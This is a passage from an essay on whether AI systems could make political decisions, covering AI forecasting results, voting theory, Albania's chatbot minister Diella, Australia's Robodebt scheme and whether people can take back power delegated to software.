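- *They are better at predicting what a policy will do.* In the flood town, this means estimating how much damage the wall and the basin would prevent.
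- *They are better at weighing values.* Somebody has to decide how many flooded shops are as bad as one flooded home.
- *They are better at settling who bears the cost.* The town has to decide which households pay for the barriers and whether the village downstream gets compensation.

The last two differ because people can share values and still disagree about who should pay. Everyone in the town may think homes matter more than shops, while each district thinks the other should pay for them. A system could also be excellent at prediction without being particularly good at the rest.

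### Forecasting events

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants in this seasonal competition forecast events such as the price of Brent crude oil or whether an American state would restrict new data centres. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs the cup, had reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

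The cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and its questions extend only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results". In a more direct comparison in spring 2026, Metaculus had a team of ten professionals and a team of leading bots answer the same 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, a gap small enough to be due to chance, compared with 20 points a year earlier. Even so, nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

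In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment does forecasting for clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem with the old forecasts.

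On short-term questions with a clear answer, the best automated systems are probably close to the best people in accuracy, and they are much cheaper to consult.

### Forecasting what a policy would change

Governments have started to use AI forecasting systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that Mantic, a forecasting start-up, has worked for the British government. But a council choosing a policy needs to know what difference the policy would make, not just what is likely to happen.

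A "conditional" forecast estimates what will happen if a town builds a flood wall. Such a forecast can mislead about the wall's effect, because towns tend to build walls where they expect bad floods, so towns with walls may suffer more damage than towns without them. A "causal" forecast compares the same town with and without the wall. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

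The best evidence on causal forecasts comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the effects, which were published after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect found in the other papers. If a standard deviation in households' yearly flood losses were 2,000 euros, the model would typically be wrong by about 106 euros and the simple guess by 164.

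The models also estimated the uncertainty of their forecasts fairly well. Each gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges did so 75% to 83% of the time.

The findings are impressive, but Vivalt compared the models with simple guesses, not with economists. The sample included only results that closely matched a detailed plan, and those may be the easiest to forecast. The findings are also weak evidence of how well models can forecast the effects of a flood basin, which no one can assign to towns at random and then observe through the worst storm of the century.

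A model may also forecast a policy's results accurately while using little information about the policy itself. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested this in medicine by hiding the treatment from models that predicted the results of registered trials. The large model's skill score fell only from 0.570 to 0.462, so most of its skill came from other details, such as who could join the trial. A flood model might similarly predict the town's losses well from data about the river, but be poor at estimating what difference the wall would make.

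The wording of a request can also affect a model's answer. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 past policies. On the harder questions, the models had to say whether something had increased, decreased or not changed significantly. They were right 72% of the time when asked plainly, but only 34% of the time when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. The set of policies is small, and newer models may be less easily misled. But an official who wanted a particular answer could try putting a similar false claim in the prompt.

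*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts than less capable ones when growth keeps accelerating and may suddenly change course, a pattern common in epidemics and finance. Governments are especially likely to want help at such times.

### When a crowd beats a better judge

Even if a machine predicts better than any one person, a large group of people may do better still. In his jury theorem of 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is independently right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

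Suppose 1,001 residents vote on whether the wall or the basin would prevent more damage, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The probability that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(1001, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(1001 − k), summed over k from 501 to 1,001

Here k is the number of correct votes and C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 1,001 voters. On average about 551 residents are right, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority needs only 501 correct votes, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. A system that is right 90% of the time is therefore far more accurate than any single resident but less accurate than their majority vote.

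If every resident asks the system and copies its answer, the majority is right only 90% of the time. The group judges worse than before, even though each resident judges better, because their mistakes no longer cancel out.

It takes surprisingly few copiers to do this. If 101 residents copy the system and it is wrong, the other 900 must cast at least 501 correct votes for the majority to be right. They cast 495 on average and reach 501 about 36% of the time, so the majority's overall accuracy falls to about 94%. With 201 copiers, the others almost never outvote the system's mistakes, and accuracy falls to 90%.

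The theorem's assumptions often fail even without AI. Residents who read the same newspaper may share its mistakes, and a broken river gauge can make most of them wrong. If each of 1,001 residents were right only 45% of the time, the majority would be right less than 0.1% of the time. If each were right 51% of the time, which meets Condorcet's condition, the majority would be right about 74% of the time, less often than the system that is right 90% of the time.

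Combining mach
ines' answers does little to improve accuracy when the answers share the same mistakes. One researcher asked each model every question ten times and took the majority answer, but this raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%. Ten independent answers, each 79.6% accurate, would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, but the models mostly repeated their mistakes. Metaculus found that combining a few strong bots helped a little, while adding dozens of weaker ones lowered the team's accuracy.

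A town could protect itself by asking residents for their own estimates before showing them the system's. This would help only when a question has a right answer and voters are trying to find it. A shopkeeper who votes for the wall because it protects her shop is not estimating the total damage.

### Political leanings and consistency

Designers can't use the next flood to test how a system weighs shops against homes, but they can check whether it favours one side. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. The models' answers differed from those of the population groups studied about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people.

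The results of such tests may depend partly on the questionnaire. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave different answers when they could write freely than when they had to pick an option, and that rewording a question could also change the answer. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results do not show how current systems lean, but they show why one questionnaire is not enough. If a system treats one home as worth six shops under one wording and two under another, the town cannot tell which ratio it would apply to the budget.

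Human councillors are inconsistent and biased too, and a consistent machine might improve on them in that respect. But a machine can be consistent and still judge badly, for example by always counting a basement flat as half a home.

### Innerarity's missing objective

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that better data or more computing power would not enable AI to take over politics. A machine can search for the best way to meet a given objective, but political questions are often disputes about the objective itself. People also revise their aims as they argue, so records of what they wanted before cannot settle what they should aim for next. More data about the flood town would improve the damage estimates, but it would not show whether damage in euros was the right thing to count.

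Innerarity's argument does not need a word as strong as "impossibility". He accepts that people might hand political decisions to AI, but denies that this would give them better political judgement. Diálogo Político (2025) makes a similar distinction: algorithms can identify preferences and measure a policy's effects, but are of little use when people decide on the criteria and objectives.

One reply is that a machine could learn its objectives from people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and keep learning from their behavior. Such a system would not need a fixed objective. It could survey residents on how they would trade off shops against homes, track changes in their answers, and survey them again after a public meeting.

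This answers part of Innerarity's argument, because a system that keeps asking people about their aims can adjust when those aims change. But learning what people want is different from judging what they should want, especially on an issue they have not yet thought about. His later work, *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*, concludes that human political decisions remain inevitable whatever the technology. The residents also want different things, so a system with perfect knowledge of each resident's wishes would still have to combine them.

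### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a short list of apparently modest conditions. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule can do all of the following:

- Produce a complete and consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- Put one option above another if everyone does.
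- Rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two.
- Avoid having a dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose a third of the town ranks the wall first, then the basin, then moving houses off the flood plain. Another third ranks the basin first, then moving, then the wall. The rest rank moving first, then the wall, then the basin. Two thirds prefer the wall to the basin, two thirds prefer the basin to moving, and two thirds prefer moving to the wall, so whichever option the town chooses, most residents would prefer a particular alternative.

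Awarding points avoids this circle but fails the third condition. Suppose each of 100 residents gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. If 55 of them rank the wall first and the basin second, and 45 rank the basin first and the wall second, the wall wins by 155 points to 145. The 45 then read a report about moving houses and rank that option second, ahead of the wall. The wall drops to 110 points and the basin wins with 145, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

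No rule meets all four conditions, so whoever picks the rule also decides which condition to give up. Arrow's theorem therefore undermines the claim that a machine could simply calculate what the people want. It doesn't show that people would combine their wishes better than a machine would, because elections have the same limitation.

There are ways around the theorem. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if residents disagree only about the height of the wall and each likes a height less the further it is from their ideal. Software can also collect ratings of how strongly people feel, which the rankings in Arrow's proof don't include. But using those ratings requires deciding whether one resident's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's, and whether people with strong feelings should count for more.

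### Who pays for the barriers

The flood town borrowed 300,000 euros for removable barriers in the old centre. If the 1,500 homes in the two districts share the bill equally, each pays 200 euros. If only the old centre's 300 homes pay, each owes 1,000. Software can quickly calculate both bills, and could also calculate bills based on income or property value. It could also show the council that some households would be unable to pay.

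Every councillor who lives in either district would gain from one of these bills, while the software has no stake in the outcome. But it can still apply a contestable idea of fairness. For example, the principle "those who benefit should pay" favours the eastern district, while "we protect one another" favours the old centre.

Better predictions can narrow the dispute without settling what residents owe one another. For example, if they showed that the barriers would also keep the road to the eastern district's clinic open, it would be harder to defend charging only the old centre.

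### What evidence would settle the three questions

To test predictions, researchers could record forecasts from AI systems, officials and superforecasters before councils choose a policy, and check them years later. The forecasts should also cover the options that councils reject. Researchers can observe only what happened under the policy each town chose, so the best tests would use policies that governments introduce at random or in stages. Researchers could also hide the policy from the system, as in the medical test, to see how much of its skill depends on knowing what the government did.

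Some of this work has begun. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, a forecasting community and AI systems. Astral Codex Ten describes tests at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. If AI beat officials in repeated tests across many kinds of policy, including over several years, that would mostly answer the first question.

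On questions of value, researchers could test whether a system gives the same weight to a home however the question is worded, and whether it changes its answer for relevant reasons. They could also ask people on both sides, after careful discussion, whether the system's weighing was better than their own. If nearly all said yes, that would be serious evidence in the system's favour, but not proof, since they might share a bias. If they stayed divided, researchers would have no agreed answers to score the system against.

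Evidence about costs can show who would lose, by how much, and whether they had been promised something else. A council could also ask residents to choose between two ways of dividing the bill without telling them which one software produced or which district to imagine living in. If most preferred the software's version, the council would have a good reason to consider it. But households in the old centre know where they live, and some may still refuse to accept that 1,000 euros is their fair share.

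## Does automation remove human power or move it?

Even if a system divided the bill for the flood barriers more fairly than any councillor, people would still have to build it, set it up and update it. If one of them could change a household's bill at will, the councillors' power would have moved to that person. Automation removes a power only if nobody else gains it. Sparks and Jayaram's hope that software can free citizens from the will of officials depends on that condition. So did a promise that Albania's government made in 2025, when it announced that a chatbot would become a minister.

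### How a chatbot became a minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the state agency AKSHI developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and still runs it.

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI-generated minister, would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reports his promise that decisions on tenders, in which companies compete for contracts, would move from the ministries "into the hands of Diella". He called it "100% incorruptible". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission's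 annual reports regularly criticise corruption in Albania's procurement.

A week later, Rama presented his programme to parliament, and an avatar in traditional Albanian dress appeared on the screens. It said "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", DW reports. It also said it had no personal ambitions or interests. The speech was a recorded video, so people who do have ambitions and interests presumably approved the script. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

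The legal arrangement was more modest than the announcement. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded two weeks after the announcement that Diella was not really part of the government. Diella had no staff or budget of its own. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a system in which a human procurement expert reviews each recommendation before it becomes official. If that is accurate, people would keep the final decision on every tender.

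An article in European Western Balkans (2025) argues that Diella's appointment as a minister had no constitutional basis, because Albanian law makes no provision for an AI minister. It also warns that patronage networks could work more efficiently behind a façade of innovation, since the government controls the data and no independent body checks the system. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that the opposition Democratic Party announced it would challenge the decree. The party later asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for Diella's decisions.

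The decree names Rama, but El País reports that the government never designated anyone as legally responsible for individual decisions. A company that loses a tender needs to know whose decision it can challenge and who has to produce the reasons. It cannot learn either from the fact that the prime minister set up the system.

### The investigation of Diella's makers

In December 2025, Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime (SPAK) took action against the heads of AKSHI, the agency that runs e-Albania and other systems that hold sensitive information. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about 59 million euros. Prosecutors allege that officials chose the winners in advance and inflated the value of contracts, to the benefit of companies linked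 to two businessmen. They also allege that those involved threatened competitors to make them withdraw complaints, and in one case held a businessman against his will.

No court has yet tested these accusations. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors had charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies by August 2026 but had not indicted any of them. A special court approved the seizure of assets worth more than 40 million euros, and an appeals court later overturned part of the seizure.

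The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and nobody has found signs that the accused used Diella, so the case is not evidence that Diella is corrupt. The case matters because the allegations include many ways of fixing a tender, and a program that scored every bid fairly would stop only some of them.

| Stage of a tender | How someone could fix it | What an honest scoring program would do |
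|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Require a part that only one company makes | Reject every other company |
| Setting the price limit | Set it far above the market price | Accept an inflated bid below the limit |
| Receiving bids | Threaten rivals until they withdraw | Rank the bids that remain |
| Scoring bids | Give a friend's bid extra marks | Apply the same formula to every bid |
| Hearing complaints | Threaten the company that complained | Nothing, once the complaint has gone |

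Even at the scoring stage, whoever chooses the formula has a good deal of power. Suppose the flood town receives two bids for its removable barriers. One company asks 270,000 euros for barriers that engineers rate 60 out of 100 for quality. Another asks 300,000 for barriers they rate 90. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price and the more expensive one gets 90.

The cheaper bid wins by 92 points to 90 if price counts for 80% of the total, but the bid with the better barriers wins by 90 to 84 if price counts for 60%. An official who has seen the bids could therefore choose the winner by choosing the weight, even though the software would apply that weight without favouritism. Fixing the weights before the bids arrive would remove much of this power, though an official who knew the two companies well might still guess which weight would suit each one.

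According to McCarthy Tétrault, Diella also has a role in earlier stages, including drafting the specification and setting price limits. That could help, for instance if the software flagged a requirement that only one company could meet. But somebody would decide which past contracts it learned from and whether anyone had to act on the warning.

### What Diella has decided

Public accounts up to November 2026 do not identify any tender that Diella decided. In September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that its role in tenders was still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that the people in charge had only just finished writing its technical specifications. In the Media and Information Agency's undated announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet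 publike*, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj said the government hoped to introduce AI in procurement by the following autumn.

Diella does, however, do real work on e-Albania. According to a video message quoted in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it has had more than 3 million interactions and helped to issue over 160,000 documents. These are the government's own figures. The newest version lets people describe what they need in ordinary language, then opens the right service and helps them complete the steps. In a speech on 2 November 2026, reported in Tv Klan's *Rama prezanton reformën në administratën publike* (2026), Rama described Diella as a servant that now does much of the work e-Albania users once did themselves.

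The same video message was part of the launch of a new centralised procurement model, which *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) covered on 17 November. According to the message, Diella's task is to "contribute" to transforming procurement. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so companies would no longer have to gather papers for every bid. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that work on the system was only beginning.

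Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he said the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand. This is a considerable and sensible change from handing over the decisions.

Diella has not had the chance to succeed or fail, so it is a poor test of whether automation prevents corruption. But the plans do suggest where new power might appear. If every tender uses the same virtual file on a company, an official who can wrongly mark the company as owing tax could exclude it from all of them. Under the old system, he would have needed help from whoever handled each tender.

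### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme settled a very large number of cases. Between 2016 and 2019, the government used it to look for people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered longer periods, so the scheme used average income when people did not supply other evidence.

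Take a woman who earns 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half, so that averaging shows 1,000 dollars every fortnight. Suppose she correctly claims a simplified benefit of 550 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights without work, and that this benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. At the averaged income, she would have been due only:

550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 100 dollars

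The rule therefore treats 450 dollars of each payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights, it produces a debt of 5,850 dollars for someone who owes nothing.

Averaging income gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim unemployment benefits because their income has just changed. The rule was therefore least reliable for the people it was most likely to reach, and software could produce wrong results even when it applied the rule perfectly.

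Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for payslips. The automated system could start about as many in a week. People also had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. Officials lost some discretion, but it did not pass to the people who received the notices, who had to disprove debts that the government had never properly established.

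In 2021, when the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement for the people affected, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people under the scheme and collected about 751 million from some 381,000 of them.

### Who was responsible for Robodebt

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and traced it to decisions by ministers and senior officials.

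In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, took the proposal to cabinet in 2015. Officials had told him it would need new legislation, but the version that went to cabinet indicated that it would not. The commission found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejected the finding. The commission also found that the head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

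The commission also criticised officials who misled the ombudsman after people began to complain, and a minister who used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. It referred several people to other authorities for possible civil or criminal action.

Robodebt moved power upwards. Officials who had once decided whether a payslip explained a gap in someone's record now had much less to decide, while a few people at the top could apply a rule to hundreds of thousands of cases at once. They had already been in charge of the officials, but an instruction to staff might have met with objections in every office. Some staff did object to Robodebt, but the software kept producing debts.

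### The coding elite and the owners of the machines

Sociologists have given more attention to people who gain power because they understand or own the technology. In *The Society of Algorithms* (2021), Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call them the "coding elite", a group that includes software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, many of whom move between these roles. Burrell and Fourcade argue that this group's power comes from technical control over the digital means of production and from the labour of a "cybertariat" of low-paid or unpaid people who do tasks such as labelling data.

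This fits a company that writes a risk score for courts better than it fits Robodebt. Robodebt's calculation, which divided annual income by 26, required no rare skills, and programmers did not persuade Australia's cabinet to use it. The people who gained power were mostly an old elite of ministers and department heads, whom we would have missed if we had looked for power only among people who can code.

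Calloni's "sophocracy", an order in which the means of cognition are privately owned, puts more weight on ownership. The difference matters when owners and engineers disagree. The engineer who maintains the flood model needs only an afternoon to change how it counts basement flats. If the supplier's director tells her to change it back, she can comply or lose her job. The director therefore has more power over the result, even though the engineer has technical control.

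Albania shows why neither description is enough for government. The state depends on Microsoft and OpenAI, which own technology behind Diella, and an update to one of their models might change its answers in ways officials would struggle to notice. But nothing suggests that either company influences which roads Albania builds or who wins the contracts. The allegations concern a state agency that decided what to buy and businessmen who allegedly had the means to frighten their competitors. If those allegations are true, most of the power came from public office and threats rather than from software.

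Asking who can change a particular result seems more useful than assuming that power will go to one class of people. That person may be a programmer in one town and a minister in another. It may also take several people acting together to change the result, which is usually safer.

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Farrell and Fourcade focus more on how algorithms govern than on who holds power. An algorithm sorts people into categories, as a bureaucracy does, and adjusts as people respond to it, as a market does, but using data about their behaviour rather than prices. The title refers to "high modernism", the political scientist James Scott's term for the confidence of twentieth-century planners that they could reorganise society by simplifying it.

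Bureaucratic categories can be crude, but people generally know which ones they are in. If the flood town refuses payments to tenants, the tenants can find one another and protest. A system that learns from data might refuse people who pay rent late, live near a bus depot and submit claims at night, and it might change the combination next month. Those people would have no name for their category and no easy way to discover that they share it. Farrell and Fourcade also warn that the results of such systems can look like a plain expression of what people want, even though they depend heavily on design.

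This would move power to operators who can see the categories, even if nobody at the top intended it. They would have an advantage over people who cannot see them.

### Can people inspect code more easily than habits?

Defenders of automation can reply that officials' habits are harder to inspect than almost any program. An inspector who is slightly stricter with people who speak a foreign language may not know it herself. A court can question her, but it cannot send her the same claim again with only the language changed. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that, with the right rules on keeping records and data, regulators looking for discrimination could examine an algorithm's choices in ways they cannot examine a person's mind.

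Robodebt partly supports them, because it applied the same rule in every case. In November 2019, the government conceded in a court case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The concession undermined the many other debts that rested on the same rule, and the government later agreed to refund the money. If hundreds of officials had each misjudged incomes in their own way, Amato's case might not have helped anyone else.

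It took more than three years to get that far, even though the rule involved only simple arithmetic. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, had already decided in 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal to a higher body, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Claimants who won escaped their debts, but the rule continued to apply to everyone else.

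Code can be easier to inspect than human judgment, provided that outsiders are allowed to see it and a finding against it applies beyond one case. Those conditions depend on law and institutions at least as much as on the software. A learning system is harder to audit because the rule an auditor tested in March may have changed by June. Operators can keep old versions, but they have to decide to do so before anyone complains.

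Albania's plan for manual checks could meet some of these conditions. Losing bidders have a strong reason to read the file and usually know the business well enough to spot a strange requirement. But the government classified some of the AKSHI procedures under investigation as state secrets. If future checks excluded such contracts, companies could inspect routine purchases, such as office chairs, but not the purchase of the government's computer systems. A right to inspect the file also would not help a company that was too frightened to use that right.

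### What would show that power had gone

An honest test would start before the software arrives. Researchers would record who can influence each stage of a decision, then look for the same influence afterwards, including among people who had none before. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- *Exceptions.* Investigators could try to find anyone able to change the result for a named person or company, and see whether doing so leaves a record that outsiders can read.
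- *Changes of staff.* If similar cases start to come out differently whenever a new director or supplier takes over, somebody still has discretion.
- *Changes to the rules.* A public log could show who altered a weight or threshold, and whether they did it before or after learning which cases it would affect.
- *Results.* Auditors could compare how often well-connected companies win before and after automation, after allowing for the price and quality of their bids.

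The last comparison can mislead if auditors look only at the companies that were favoured before automation. Suppose companies linked to procurement officials win 40% of the town's contracts by value, and companies linked to its software supplier win 5%. After automation, the companies linked to officials win 10% and those linked to the supplier win 35%. A report on corruption among officials would show a large improvement. But the two groups together still win 45%, so someone else is probably granting the favours now.

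If the combined share fell to 15% and stayed there through changes of government and supplier, there would be a much stronger case that automation had removed human power rather than moved it. The case would be stronger still if the town introduced the software in some departments a year before others, because a general crackdown on corruption should affect both groups. Even then, auditors would have to look for companies that had stopped bidding, because scores can be consistent even when every honest competitor has left the market.

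Automation can be worth having even if it leaves people with some power. A speed camera prevents an officer from letting a friend off at the roadside, and the people who set the speed limit cannot easily do the same favour for one driver. But if the camera's operator can delete a photograph before anyone else sees it, the power to let a friend off has moved from the officer to the operator.

A town can sometimes remove power over individual results without any software. Suppose its first delivery of flood barriers is enough for only 40 of the shops in the old centre. The council writes every shop's name on a slip of paper and has a child draw 40 from a hat while the shopkeepers watch. Nobody can choose which shops get barriers, but the council chose to leave the basement flats out of the draw.

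## Can people hand over power and take it back?

A council that regrets allocating flood barriers by lottery can choose another method next time. Taking a decision back from an automated system may be harder, because the people who used to make it may have retired or forgotten how. Residents might still vote for such a system, but whether their vote made its rule legitimate would depend on which powers they gave up and whether they could take them back.

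### How many people want AI to govern

In 2019, Spain's IE University polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. Quartz reported that a quarter preferred AI to politicians for guiding decisions about how to govern their country. In the university's 2021 survey, the one Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not show that support doubled. Both came before ChatGPT, when few respondents had used anything like today's systems.

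Young Americans were divided in late 2025 over giving AI political power. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. They opposed taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy, by 49% to 41%, and 36% would let such a system determine people's rights. The main question asked people to suppose that AI continues to improve (The Washington Times, 2025). The poll's sponsor, the free-market Heartland Institute, presented the results as a warning.

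People report less trust in AI when they are asked about ethics. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. 23% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 64% answered "not much" or "not at all". Trust in AI to make unbiased decisions was slightly higher, at 32%.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) offered people more options. Of its participants, 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf and 8.4% wanted another person to do so, while 49.7% preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but they were internet users and two thirds were under 35, so they do not represent the world's population. Because the sample was so young, youth alone cannot explain the contrast with the Rasmussen poll. Rasmussen asked people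 to choose between AI and human lawmakers, so someone fed up with lawmakers had no third choice. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a survey in Britain and Japan that likewise found people open to politicians using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing over decisions.

In CIP's survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, about ten times the share who wanted it to decide. When asked to assume that AI is more accurate than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many people seem to share Estlund's view that being right does not give anyone authority over others.

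### What a vote can authorise

Telling a pollster that AI should govern does not give it the authority to do so, just as praising a surgeon is not consent to an operation. People may also approve of a system only because it serves them well. König warns in *New paper on digitization and democracy in Politische Vierteljahresschrift* that relying on machines only because they perform satisfactorily creates the conditions for paternalistic power and dependence, even in liberal democracies.

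A referendum, unlike a poll, is a procedure through which people give power to someone. Suppose the flood town votes by 60% to 40% to let software run its gates and spend its maintenance budget for five years, with a right to end the arrangement early. As with any other vote, the losing side has reason to accept the result because everyone had an equal vote and the losers can try again. On Stone and Mittelstadt's account, a vote like this could give the arrangement a good deal of legitimacy.

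In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argued against handing over every decision for ever. He held that a people can delegate power but cannot give away its will. It can agree with what a ruler wants today, but it cannot promise to want whatever he wants tomorrow, because it does not yet know what that will be. Rousseau therefore treated a government as an agent that the people can limit, change or dismiss. He wanted regular assemblies to open with two votes, on whether to keep the form of government and whether to keep the same people in charge of it.

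He also denied that parents could give away their children's freedom. If the flood town handed over all its decisions today, in 20 years nobody under 38 would have had a vote on the handover, assuming a voting age of 18.

John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion about individuals. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices because they express his freedom, and this choice would prevent him from making any others. The principle of freedom, Mill wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". A town that lets software run its gates for five years can learn from the result and choose again only if it has kept the right to choose.

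Defenders of permanent machine rule could argue that people already bind their successors, since no living American voted for the Constitution of 1787. But Americans can amend the Constitution, and people interpret it in the meantime, so later generations can still change the rules. A stronger argument is that the power to revoke machine rule is itself dangerous. A demagogue might persuade a frightened town to switch off excellent flood-control software and put his friends in charge of the pumps.

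Voters in a town might take power back from an automated system in anger after one bad storm. That is a good reason to make revocation slow, for example by requiring two votes six months apart. It is a much weaker reason to make revocation impossible, because the people who designed the system may also have made a mistake, and nobody could then correct it.

### Four things people need in order to revoke an arrangement

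A legal right to withdraw an automated system is of little use unless people notice that the system is failing, can judge how badly, have a replacement, and have the power to insist on withdrawing it.

The students who protested against England's exam algorithm in 2020 had all four. They saw their grades on results day and could compare them with their teachers' estimates. Those estimates were also a ready replacement, and the students' families could vote. The government gave in within days. Under Robodebt, the old way of checking incomes was still available, but each person saw only their own supposed debt, and winning an appeal did not let them stop the scheme.

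The flood town would easily notice a gate failing in a storm, but would struggle to notice software that protects one district slightly less every year. To judge what went wrong, it needs someone who can tell bad control from bad luck. To replace the software, it needs people who can run the pumps and, if software has also taken over the councillors' work, people with political skills. Lechterman points out that elected officials negotiate compromises, manage staff and meet the people affected by their decisions. Residents who had not done any of this for 20 years would need time to relearn it. To insist on taking back control, the council needs a contract it can end, the passwords, and enough money to survive a dispute with the supplier.

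A weakness in one place can undo strength in the others. Suppose that when the software fails badly, the chance that residents notice is 90%. If they notice, the chance that they judge the failure correctly is 80%. If they do, they have a 50% chance of having a workable replacement, and with one, a 90% chance of being able to insist. The chance that they actually replace the software is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.324, or about 32%

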